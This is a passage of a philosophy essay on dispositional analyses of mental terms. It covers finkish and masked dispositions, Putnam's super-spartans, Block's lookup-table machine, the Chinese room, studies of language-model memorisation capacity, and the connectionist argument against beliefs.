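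Geach also doubted that "It broke because it was brittle" explains anything. He compared it to the claim by Molière's doctor that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. Place replied that this depends on the question. The doctor's answer tells us nothing about why opium in general puts people to sleep, but if we ask why a particular patient fell asleep, it helps to hear that it was the opium, since something else might have caused it. Similarly, "because she knows French" is a fair explanation of why a woman laughed at a French joke, since she might have been laughing out of politeness, but a poor explanation of why she generally understands French.

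### The wire

The simple conditional analysis has a worse problem, which philosophers shared by word of mouth for years before Martin published it in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. Martin's wire is dead, but it is connected to a machine, the *electro-fink*, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and at once makes the wire "live for the duration of the contact" (quoted in *Minkish dispositions*). Martin then runs the machine in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead the moment a conductor touches it.

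| Wire | Is it live before anything touches it? | Would current flow if a conductor touched it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary live wire | yes | yes |
| Ordinary dead wire | no | no |
| Dead wire with the electro-fink | no | yes |
| Live wire with the machine in reverse | yes | no |

If the analysis were right, the two answers would match in every row. In *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, Schrenk (2010) takes Martin to have shown that the truth of the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

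Place disliked this kind of science fiction. He asked how the machine could detect the contact without a current, since a current would flow only if the wire were already live. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1997) makes the example more realistic by pointing out that the machine doesn't have to act instantly if the effect takes time. If we want to know whether the wire is disposed to pass enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, the reversed electro-fink could simply be a sensitive, fast-acting circuit breaker that cuts the process off halfway. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives a more everyday example, in which an object is flammable even though a man is standing by with water, determined to douse it as soon as a flame reaches it.

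Place's main defence was that such conditionals always carry an "other things being equal" clause. The full clause would exclude electro-finks and anything else that might interfere. Martin had warned that this move makes the analysis circular, because one of the things that must stay equal is the wire's disposition. Choi and Gundersen later defended the simple analysis, but *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail in similar ways.

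The wire is also a problem for the idea of inference tickets. Anyone who knows about the machine can safely infer from "A conductor is touching the wire" that current is flowing, even though the wire is dead until something touches it. So "The wire is live" has to do more than license that inference. A follower of Ryle might say that it licenses others too, such as inferences about what will happen if we unplug the machine first. But a second machine could take over when the first is unplugged, and then those inferences would also hold for a dead wire.

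### Packed glass and Lewis's repair

A *fink* removes or supplies a disposition at the moment of the test. A *mask* leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. A wine glass packed in polystyrene, for example, may survive a fall down the stairs, but it's still fragile.

Lewis set out to repair the conditional analysis to handle finks. In his main example, a sorcerer resolves to protect a fragile glass by casting a toughening spell the instant anything strikes it. Until then he does nothing to the glass, which is exactly like the others from its production line. Those are fragile, so this one is too, although it wouldn't break if struck.

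Lewis assumes that every disposition has a *causal basis*, meaning a property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. (He avoids the phrase "categorical basis", because he wants to leave open whether the basis is itself the disposition.) He then builds up the conditions for a glass to be fragile:

1. The glass now has some property B, and B is intrinsic to it, so that an exact duplicate would have B too.
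2. If something struck the glass, and the glass kept B for long enough, it would break. This takes care of the sorcerer, since we are to suppose that B survives his spell.
3. The blow and B would together cause the breaking. Otherwise B could be the wrong sort of property. Suppose a second sorcerer plans to make a tough glass fragile as soon as something strikes it. That glass would keep its colour and break, but it isn't fragile now, and its colour has nothing to do with the matter.
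4. Nothing else intrinsic to the glass would be part of the cause. Otherwise a glass could count as fragile when it has only half of what it needs and would gain the other half on impact.

Putting these together gives the repaired analysis:

> x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, if s happened at t and x kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together cause x to give r, and would be the complete cause as far as x's intrinsic properties are concerned.

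Lewis called this "an unlovely mouthful". He rejected a shorter version, that the glass would break if something struck it and its intrinsic character stayed the same, because a glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same couldn't bend or vibrate, and so couldn't break.

The repair doesn't handle the packed glass, which keeps B throughout its fall and doesn't break. Lewis thought this might just be a question of how we describe the disposition. A poison kills people who swallow it, except when they take the antidote. We can say that the antidote masks the poison's disposition to kill, or that the poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it without the antidote. Lewis preferred the second description, which puts the exception into the stimulus. That is manageable for a poison with one antidote, but for "knows French" we would have to include every exception that Ryle allowed and many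 more, and we would soon want to use his qualifier "ordinarily" again.

Lewis has two other examples that bear more directly on neutrality about basis. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam comes running at the sound and tears the dish apart. So the dish is disposed to end up broken if struck. Lewis didn't know whether it counts as fragile, because "fragile" seems to require breaking in the standard, direct way. Yet we call HIV a lethal virus, although it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. So some dispositional words restrict how the result comes about and others don't, and we have to check each word separately. Ned Block's example of a machine that looks up all its answers is about whether "intelligent" and "understands" carry such a restriction.

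### Anna and Bernard

Anna has never learned French, but a neuroscientist is watching her and will rewire her brain so that she knows it the moment anyone asks her a question in French. It is therefore true of any question in French that, if she were asked it, she would answer as someone who knows French would. Yet when she is alone at breakfast, she doesn't know French, just as the dead wire isn't live. Lewis's analysis gives the same result, because nothing about Anna at breakfast would combine with the question to produce an answer unless the neuroscientist added something.

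Suppose instead that Anna was born with his equipment inside her skull. An exact duplicate of her would have it too, and it would produce her answers without outside help, so by Lewis's analysis she is now disposed to answer questions in French. It is hard to say how she differs from a man who hasn't spoken French since school and can't recall a word when he tries, but finds that it all comes back when a waiter addresses him. Someone who is neutral about the basis of a disposition can say that she knows French. To deny this, we would need a view about the basis, perhaps that the words must already be stored in her before she hears the question. The ordinary use of "knows French" doesn't seem to settle whether she knows it.

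Bernard is like the packed glass. He knows French, but his captors gag him and tie his hands whenever a French speaker comes near. He can still follow what the visitors are saying and insult them silently. Because "knows French" is multi-track, this is enough evidence for him, but it isn't evidence for anyone else. We might explain "Bernard knows French" as meaning that he would speak it if his captors let him go. But if our neuroscientist planned to teach French to every prisoner on release, the same would be true of Bernard's cellmate, who speaks only Dutch. When we say that Bernard knows French and his cellmate doesn't, we mean that they already differ while both are tied up.

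The evidence for this has to be indirect. With a glass, we can break another from the same production line. Bernard has no duplicate, so we would have to rely on his twenty years in Lyon.

### From topic-neutral words to brain states

We can say that Bernard has something his cellmate lacks without knowing what it is. Identity theorists relied heavily on this point. In "Sensations and Brain Processes" (1959), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image. She seems to be reporting something that no surgeon would find in her brain. Smart suggested that she is saying, roughly, that something is going on in her like what goes on when her eyes are open and there is an orange in front of her in good light. He called her report topic-neutral, a term he took from Ryle. Because it leaves open what is going on, scientists could discover that it is a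 brain process without contradicting her.

Smart was concerned with sensations. Place had defended a similar view of consciousness three years earlier, but he expressly left out knowing, believing and understanding because he thought Ryle's account of those was basically sound. Armstrong extended the strategy to the whole mind, describing a mental state as "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Place thought the difference between this and Ryle's view was "wafer thin".

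Lewis put the argument into three lines, which Owens quotes. Applied to French, they run:

- Knowledge of French is the state that occupies causal role R.
- Neural state N occupies causal role R.
- So knowledge of French is neural state N.

R might be the role of being caused by French lessons and combining with a wish for dinner to produce the right words to a waiter. The first premise is supposed to be true by definition, and the second is for neuroscience to establish. So someone can start with a description that is neutral about substance, add an empirical discovery, and become a reductive realist without changing what she means by her words.

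Ryle needed only that John be liable to cope with French. Armstrong and Lewis add that a state brings the coping about, and the argument fails without this addition. If no single state occupies R, the second premise is false. Owens describes patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters show such a patient a picture in the left half of his visual field, he can draw the object with his left hand but will deny having seen anything. No single state of his brain does everything we would expect of a belief about the picture.

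Even where a single state underlies a disposition, the disposition may not be that state. Elizabeth Prior and her allies identify fragility with the property of having *some* basis or other, not with the basis itself. One advantage of this view is that fragile things made of different materials have something in common. If "knows French" works like that, then John's neural state makes him a knower of French, but it isn't his knowledge. Lewis wrote that he would side with Prior about dispositions if forced to choose, so his argument about mental states doesn't automatically carry over to understanding if understanding is a disposition.

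### Whether the word picks out anything inside

Owens rejects the argument more thoroughly. He thinks "the occupant" of a role can refer to more than one thing. If Mr Smith keeps an electrical firm's accounts as a partner in Smith & Jones Accountancy, we can say that either Mr Smith or Smith & Jones has the job, but the two aren't identical. Similarly, a disposition and a brain state might both occupy a causal role without being the same thing, since one might be only a part of the other.

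Owens also denies that a disposition is an inner property. Sugar dissolves in water because of the chemistry of both. "Sugar is soluble in water" and "Water is disposed to dissolve sugar" describe the same fact, he argues, so neither names something inside the sugar. He says the same about Bob's fear of spiders, which depends on Bob's brain but also on what spiders are like, including their spindly legs. He thinks having a disposition means standing in a certain relation to other things, actual and possible. If God decided to turn every sugar cube into a diamond on contact with water, sugar cubes would acquire a new disposition, though nothing in them had changed.

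Lewis would have said that this disposition belonged to God. His own example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will suffer for it, but we don't want to say that the disposition that protects him is his own, since it belongs to his brother.

Lewis seems to have the stronger case about understanding. If a student answers every question in French because a fluent friend is whispering in her ear, she is well placed to answer French questions, but it is the friend who knows French. Water has a part in dissolving sugar, as Owens says, but it doesn't explain why a sugar cube dissolves and a marble in the same cup doesn't. Armstrong's two panes were in the same warehouse, so their surroundings don't explain the difference between them either. If two students read the same copy of *Le Monde* in the same room and only one can follow it,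 the difference lies in the students. Owens's argument does show that we needn't expect to find that difference in one place, or to find a single state that corresponds to the word "understanding".

### What a speaker can leave open

In all of these cases, mental-state terms can still be neutral about what a thing is made of. Lewis's causal basis for a disposition could be silicon, and even the argument for identifying mental states with brain states depends on a definition of mental states that doesn't mention brains.

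Neutrality about whether disposition statements state facts is hard to defend. Geach pointed out that if ascribing a disposition is only issuing an inference ticket, then "The rubber has begun to lose its elasticity" is about a ticket that has begun to expire. But the sentence is about the rubber, which may have been deteriorating in a drawer for years without anyone drawing inferences about it. Similarly, a woman can lose most of her French between the ages of twenty and sixty without once trying to speak it, and "She used to know French" then states a fact about a change in her. Price and Martin could agree, since they thought a disposition was itself a real feature of the thing that has it.

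Mental-state terms are still partly neutral about what underlies a disposition. A speaker who says that Bernard knows French leaves open which arrangement in him is responsible, whether it is one state or a dozen, and whether it consists entirely of further dispositions. But she is committed to there being something about Bernard, even as he sits there gagged, that distinguishes him from his Dutch cellmate. If she learned that there was no such difference, and that someone had always been whispering the French to him, she would take back what she had said.

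## People who never show pain and a machine that looks up its answers

Bernard's captors stop him from showing that he knows French. In *Brains and Behavior*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) imagined people who stop themselves from showing pain. He was arguing against analytical behaviourism. By then hardly anyone still claimed that talk about minds translates fully into talk about behaviour, but Putnam thought that many philosophers held the weaker view that statements about minds imply some statements about behaviour simply because of what mental words mean. For example, it might be part of the meaning of "pain" that people in pain normally wince or cry out.

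### Super-spartans

Putnam's *super-spartans* have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, sweat or grit their teeth. They may admit they are in agony, but in a pleasant, well-modulated voice. They dislike pain as much as we do, but hide it for ideological reasons.

A behaviourist might reply that super-spartan children still scream, and that this is enough to connect the word "pain" with behaviour. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born fully acculturated. They can already talk, do multiplication and argue about politics, and they share their parents' views about showing pain. If we talked one adult out of those views, he would begin to wince, and he might tell us that his pains were no worse than before. Putnam thought it would be absurd to say that we may ascribe pain to the whole species only because this one man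 changed his mind.

In the second stage, the *super-super-spartans* also give up talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family, but he never screams. If this story is coherent, then "He is in pain" implies nothing about behaviour, not even about what he will normally or probably do.

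Putnam held that pains cause behaviour, and he compared them to diseases. Doctors used to recognise polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms had never had polio. "Polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, so the doctors weren't changing the word's meaning. Similarly, pain is the feeling that normally makes people wince and say "ouch", and like other causes, it can occur without its usual effects.

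A behaviourist may object that nobody could test whether a super-super-spartan was in pain. Putnam replied that other methods could test it, although watching him could not. Suppose scientists detect waves from human brains that a simple code turns into English, and the English matches what people are thinking. If the same code works on the super-super-spartans, we have good reason to believe what we read. Putnam allowed that further evidence could overturn this conclusion. For example, a second set of waves might decode into gloating about how well the super-super-spartans had fooled us.

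### Hidden pain and hidden understanding

The story is a serious problem for both versions of behaviourism. It is less of a problem for Ryle, who counted silent thinking and imagining among the ways people exercise their dispositions. The man who worries about disgracing his family does a lot of both. He also seems disposed to scream, but his fear of disgrace masks the disposition, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

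Even if he had no inclination to scream and didn't dwell on the pain, it seems he might still be hurting. "Pain" appears to name something happening to him, whatever he is inclined to do about it.

Removing the dispositions has a different result for understanding than for pain. Suppose a spy knows French and never lets it show. We say that she knows it because she can follow the conversation at the next table and could join in if she chose. If she couldn't follow it, couldn't join in however much she wanted to, and never had a French word come to mind, she would have nothing left that could count as knowing French. She might still feel that she understood it, but Ryle's student felt the same about an argument he couldn't paraphrase. Putnam points out that nobody can have a severe pain without knowing it. People are often wrong, however, about whether they have understood something, and they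 find out by trying to use it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block noticed another limit to Putnam's case. The super-spartans show only that no disposition to behave is *necessary* for pain. The same holds for intelligence, since an intelligent machine might believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. But we can easily answer this by saying that intelligence is a *capacity* to act intelligently, which paralysed people and perfect actors keep even when they can't or won't use it. It is harder to show that such a capacity isn't *sufficient* for intelligence. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is less clear how anything could pretend to be intelligent, whatever we asked it, without being intelligent. Block set out to describe a machine that does this.

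### The lookup machine

Block started from the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left the judge's verdict out of the definition he attacks, which says that something is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, so anything that isn't intelligent in this sense doesn't understand anything.

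His machine works as follows.

1. The programmers choose a length for the conversation, say an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so there is a finite number of sequences of sentences that anyone could type in the time.
2. They go through all these sequences and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies sound like one person's, they might use what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
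3. They record the sequences they have kept on tape.
4. Someone types a sentence, A. The machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
5. The person types C. The machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the person might say at each point. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because in both versions it only searches and copies.

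He thought the same method would work for a robot. If Martians' eyes sent their brains pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs, there would be finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many series of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every series, along with what a Martian would do in response. If human senses also have limited resolution, a table like this could control a robot that behaved like a person in every situation.

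### The argument for psychologism

Block uses *psychologism* for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He describes Ryle's book as a direct attack on this view, since Ryle said he was inquiring into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents" and not into causes. The argument can be set out like this:

1. If being intelligent is the same as having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
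2. The lookup machine is possible, and it would have that capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. So being intelligent is not the same as having that capacity.
5. A person with the same capacity is intelligent, and what makes the difference is how she and the machine produce their replies.
6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

Psychologism is only the claim that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He admits that he can't say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in its processing. But he thinks he doesn't have to, just as we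 don't need a better definition of life to reject one that implies that paper clips are alive.

### The size of the table

An obvious reply is that the machine is impossible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of different inputs of 100 words is

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400.

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the table would need the atoms of 10^320 universes. Even a table for 20-word inputs would use every atom in ours, since 10,000^20 is 10^80.

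Most of those inputs are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. In the tree version, the machine needs only one reply to each remark, so if the other person types 50 of the sentences, there are 10^750 complete branches. Block also suggests using Basic English, which has 850 words, but the number of 100-word sequences is still 850^100, or about 10^293.

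Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents are defining intelligence, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers a definition, but it is less effective against Ryle if he was only describing how we use mental words. We learned to use "understands" in a world where nobody could hold a conversation by looking up the answers, so our use of the word may not settle what to say about the machine. Similarly, it didn't settle whether Anna knows French if the neuroscientist's equipment has been in her skull since birth.

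The arithmetic does show that conversation is good evidence. If something converses sensibly for an hour on any subjects we choose, we can be sure it isn't consulting a complete table.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns a similar idea into a number, which for a lookup table is the logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number of bits stored. This number shrinks as the table grows, and is around 10^-400 for a table of replies to every 100-word conversation. Block replied to Dennett that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. The same reply applies to the 2026 measure. Block also doubts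 that such a condition would be enough for intelligence. A computer might calculate the path of every particle in your body and type whatever your fingers would type. It could solve the same equations for a year without any explosion, but Block thinks it would arguably be calculating particle paths and not thinking.

### What happens when the table runs out

Another reply is that the machine and a person don't have the same dispositions, because the machine runs out of answers after an hour, while Aunt Bertha could keep talking all afternoon.

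Block points out that people can't keep a conversation going forever either. Nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, and the programmers can make the table cover a conversation longer than a human life. A critic may reply that death and boredom only interfere with an ability that has no limit of its own. Block grants this, but says that describing such an ability requires distinguishing memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, which a behaviourist isn't allowed to do. A neutral reader can use mental words, so she can say that Aunt Bertha would keep talking for as long as she lived and stayed interested.

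But the fact that the table ends doesn't show that the machine lacks understanding. Suppose people couldn't erase old memories, and anyone who reached two hundred became unable to hold a conversation. A forty-year-old would still understand what we said to her. Likewise, if the machine doesn't understand the first ten minutes of a conversation, the reason can't be that it will run out of answers in the second hour.

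### Whose intelligence it is

In Block's example, Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a method he found in a comic book. Block uses the example to argue that we already discount a performance that only reproduces someone else's intelligence. Likewise, if the machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

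This seems to help a neutral reader. She can refuse to credit the machine with understanding for the same reason she refuses to credit the student who has a fluent friend whispering the answers. She doesn't have to say that every machine's intelligence is really its programmers'. Block says that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems for itself, its intelligence would be its own, much as ours doesn't belong to our parents.

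However, Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. Nobody would have thought of its puns, so it wouldn't be echoing anyone. He says the elementary way it processes information disqualifies it. A neutral reader then has to choose between saying that the accidental machine understands and admitting that its inner workings count against it.

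### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, another American philosopher, published a similar example in 1980. A man who speaks only English sits in a room with a book of rules for matching shapes with shapes. People pass him notes written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce writing that Chinese speakers find perfectly sensible, though he doesn't understand any Chinese.

The man in Searle's room can tell us that he doesn't understand, whereas Block's machine contains nobody we could ask. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes the rule book as a lookup table, but Searle meant it to stand for any computer program. If he was right, "understands" doesn't apply to any system that only follows formal rules, which excludes far more than Block wanted to. Block thought that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that others aren't because the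 causal relations among their inner states don't mirror the relations among ours.

A neutral reader doesn't need to examine the rule book to agree that the man doesn't know Chinese, because his conduct shows that his Chinese is not connected to anything else he does. If someone shouts in Chinese that the building is on fire, he will stay in his chair, and he can't tell his wife what he has been writing about all day. Searle's critics replied that the whole system understands, including the rules and the paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. But the man still wouldn't be able to tell his wife what he had written.

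### When two things behave alike

The same point applies to Block's machine on its teletype. Suppose Aunt Bertha and the machine both type "I'd come, but my knee is bad today". Aunt Bertha may limp to the doctor tomorrow, but the machine has no knee and can't go anywhere. The two behave alike if "behaviour" means letters on a page, but the word normally means much more. In a text for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block similarly observes that the motions of a throw might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get rid of ants. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a peer-reviewed reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows it to be unintelligent.

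Tanney (2004), in *On the Conceptual, Psychological, and Moral Status of Zombies*, puts "behaviourally indistinguishable" in quotation marks in her full title. There is good reason to be wary of the phrase, since it suggests that we could compare two creatures' behaviour before deciding whether either understands anything. But we can't tell whether someone has declined an invitation, or only typed some words, without knowing whether there was an invitation and what she did when the day came. The machine on the teletype doesn't behave like Aunt Bertha at all once we include the circumstances.

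The robot can limp to the doctor as convincingly as anyone. Tanney argues that it would be unprincipled to withhold mental terms from the robot, or from any creature that behaves like us and would continue to behave that way, however different it is inside. Her grounds are explanatory and moral, not behaviourist, and they come from the way we ordinarily defend our claims about one another's minds.

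Philosophers have imagined several kinds of duplicate that might lack a mind. Block's lookup robot is among the least like us, because it copies only our behaviour. A robot run by a crowd of tiny people might also copy the organisation of a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes philosophical zombies as physically identical to us but without conscious experience.

Suppose we discovered that a colleague of twenty years, who has found the mistakes in our proofs and sat with us in hospital, is a lookup robot. We would go on asking her to check our work, and most of us would hesitate before switching her off. These reactions make Tanney's view appealing. But the colleague's usefulness and kindness don't settle whether she understood the proofs, and we might hesitate only because we weren't sure.

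### Are language models lookup tables?

Some critics describe language models in ways that suggest a lookup table. Yetman quotes several, including a well-known description of a model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, but argues that models sometimes do more than this. Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. Its best version made legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then trained it on games with a quarter of the possible lines of play removed, and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, although it could not have stored replies to positions absent from its training games.

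Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairings at random. They also rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours the same. The figure was then 36%, even though the model is unlikely to have seen those pairings before.

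Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, agree that language models aren't literally Block's machine. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that isn't in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that limit. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model processes. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing something about them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. The researchers calculated how many bits each model had stored. As they added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off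 at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 for its own family of models. Morris and colleagues also say that their own estimate is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to use the space. These differences hardly matter for the comparison with Block's machine, because a table of replies to 100-word inputs needs 10^400 entries, while a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store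 about a five-hundredth of a bit for each token.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached their storage capacity. After that, they stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text they had never seen.

None of this shows that language models understand anything. Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program wasn't a table of conversations either. It was two hundred lines long, and it could produce sentences nobody had written before by putting a user's own words into a question. We deny that it understood its users because it couldn't keep up a conversation with anyone who deliberately tested it.

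Some methods fall between looking up an answer and working it out. Yetman describes a translation program that has the French for "cat" and "kitten" stored and is then given "kitty". It compares pairs of letters, finds that "kitty" has more in common with "kitten" than with "cat", and offers *chaton*. Some critics think that language models do something like this on an enormous scale. Yetman replies that such a program would still use inner representations of its input, but he leaves open whether these amount to understanding. Millière and Buckner describe a related worry, that models do well on questions close to their training examples and fail on others. They say that superficially rewording a task can sometimes make a model's performance collapse. For a neutral reader, this is the right sort of evidence against understanding, since it concerns what a model can and can't do.

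### How much neutrality is left

Someone who accepts that the lookup robot understands can remain wholly neutral about which inner arrangement underlies a disposition to behave with understanding. Denying that the robot understands means saying that "understands" rules out at least one such arrangement. A tutor doubts a student who has memorised the answers because the student will fail when the questions change, but that reason doesn't apply to the robot, which has an answer to every question that anyone could ask.

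The restriction might be small. Lewis thought that "fragile" may apply only to things that break in the standard, direct way, and "understands" may similarly require that a person's replies don't each come from a separate entry in a table. The person could still have neurons, silicon or Martian machinery. The restriction even allows for Stich's divided mind, since each of its two systems can deal with problems that are new to it.

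The way we explain behavior gives us a better reason for drawing the line here than the feeling that the robot is like a toaster. When we say that a student understands a proof, we usually mean to explain several things at once, such as why she found a mistake on Monday and why she could restate the argument on Tuesday. The robot's successes have separate explanations. It found the mistake because of one entry and restated the argument because of another, and we could erase either entry without affecting the other. Saying that the robot understands the proof would still help us predict what it will do next, but it would no longer explain why the robot does it.

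Tanney could reply that prediction is most of what we want from the word. But anyone who excludes the lookup table because she finds the explanation too thin has made inner workings relevant. She can't then tell a critic of language models that how they produce their answers never matters. She has to find out whether they produce them in a way she would exclude, and judging by Block's particle calculator, using a lookup table may not be the only such way.

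## A small neural network and the case against belief

The lookup robot stores each reply in a separate entry, and that was a reason to deny that it understands anything. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described a small neural network that stores nothing separately. They argued that if human memory works like this network, beliefs do not exist.

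### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

They call the system Network A. It is a small neural network, whose units pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths, or *weights*. Sixteen input units feed four hidden units, which feed one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a *bias*, a number it adds to what it receives. Whatever the network learns has to be in these 73 weights and biases.

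The network receives each proposition as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur", for example, is 11000011 00001111. An output close to 1 counts as "true" and an output close to 0 as "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten truths, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six falsehoods, such as "Fish have fleas". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases to reduce errors, and training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood.

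The network also gave the right answers to two propositions that weren't in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". The codes for dogs, cats and fish each differ from the other two in exactly four digits, so the coding doesn't make a cat any more like a dog than like a fish. Presumably the network picked up the likeness between cats and dogs from its training.

The network doesn't seem to have a part that stores "Dogs have fur" and does nothing else, which we would need to find to say where that proposition is stored. For instance, the seventh input unit is on for all six propositions about dogs and off for the other ten, so changing one of its weights affects all six.

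Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and nobody could point to the part of Network B that stored the seventeenth. In some older models of memory, called semantic networks, each proposition has its own node, so a researcher can delete one proposition without changing the rest.

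### From the network to the person

Ramsey and colleagues think that ordinary talk commits us to *propositional modularity*. This is the claim that beliefs are separate states, that each has a content, such as that the train is late, and that each can cause other beliefs and actions. Their evidence is the sort of thing we say about one another. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. Alice has two reasons to go to her office and acts on only one of them. We seem to treat a belief or desire as one item among many, which can disappear or lie idle while the others carry on. The argument then runs:

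1. If there are beliefs, they are separate states with contents, each of which can cause an action on one occasion and lie idle on another.
2. If human memory works like Network A, people have no such states.
3. So if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs.

They defended only this conditional conclusion. They called their networks "tiny toys" and thought it was too early to tell how well theories of this kind would do. Anyone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude instead that human memory doesn't work like Network A.

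Ramsey and colleagues also accepted two qualifications to the second premise. The first is that Network A might have separate stores that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence all over a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that finding such stores in Network A would seriously undermine the argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that this was likely. The second is that the network has to be a rival to a theory of beliefs. If it only describes the hardware on which a system of beliefs runs, the beliefs could still be as separate as the sentences in the word processor.

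The first premise may be too strict, since beliefs could exist even if we are wrong about what they are like. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets don't exist. The philosopher William Lycan expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information, but that may have few of the properties we now attribute to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that on such a permissive view, chemists should have said that phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off, was real and was oxygen. They admit that no general rule separates cases like the planets from cases like phlogiston, and that the verdict in any new case is a "judgment call".

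### Whether ordinary psychology is a theory

Phlogiston was part of a theory, and scientists stopped believing in it when they rejected that theory. Ramsey and colleagues assume that beliefs and desires are also part of a theory, as Churchland had argued. He pointed out that people explain and predict one another's behaviour remarkably well, and he thought that explanation requires laws, if only rough ones. For example, anyone who fears that *p* wants *p* not to be true, and anyone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will also believe *q*, barring confusion or distraction. He compared these to the law that a body of mass *m* under a force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*, except that the psychological laws relate propositions rather than numbers.

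A theory can be false, and Churchland thought this one had a poor record. It tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. We are hardly better than Sophocles at using it to explain what people do. It also stands apart from the physics, chemistry and neuroscience that now explain much else about us. He concluded that we should take its elimination seriously as a possibility, and said the facts so far supported nothing stronger.

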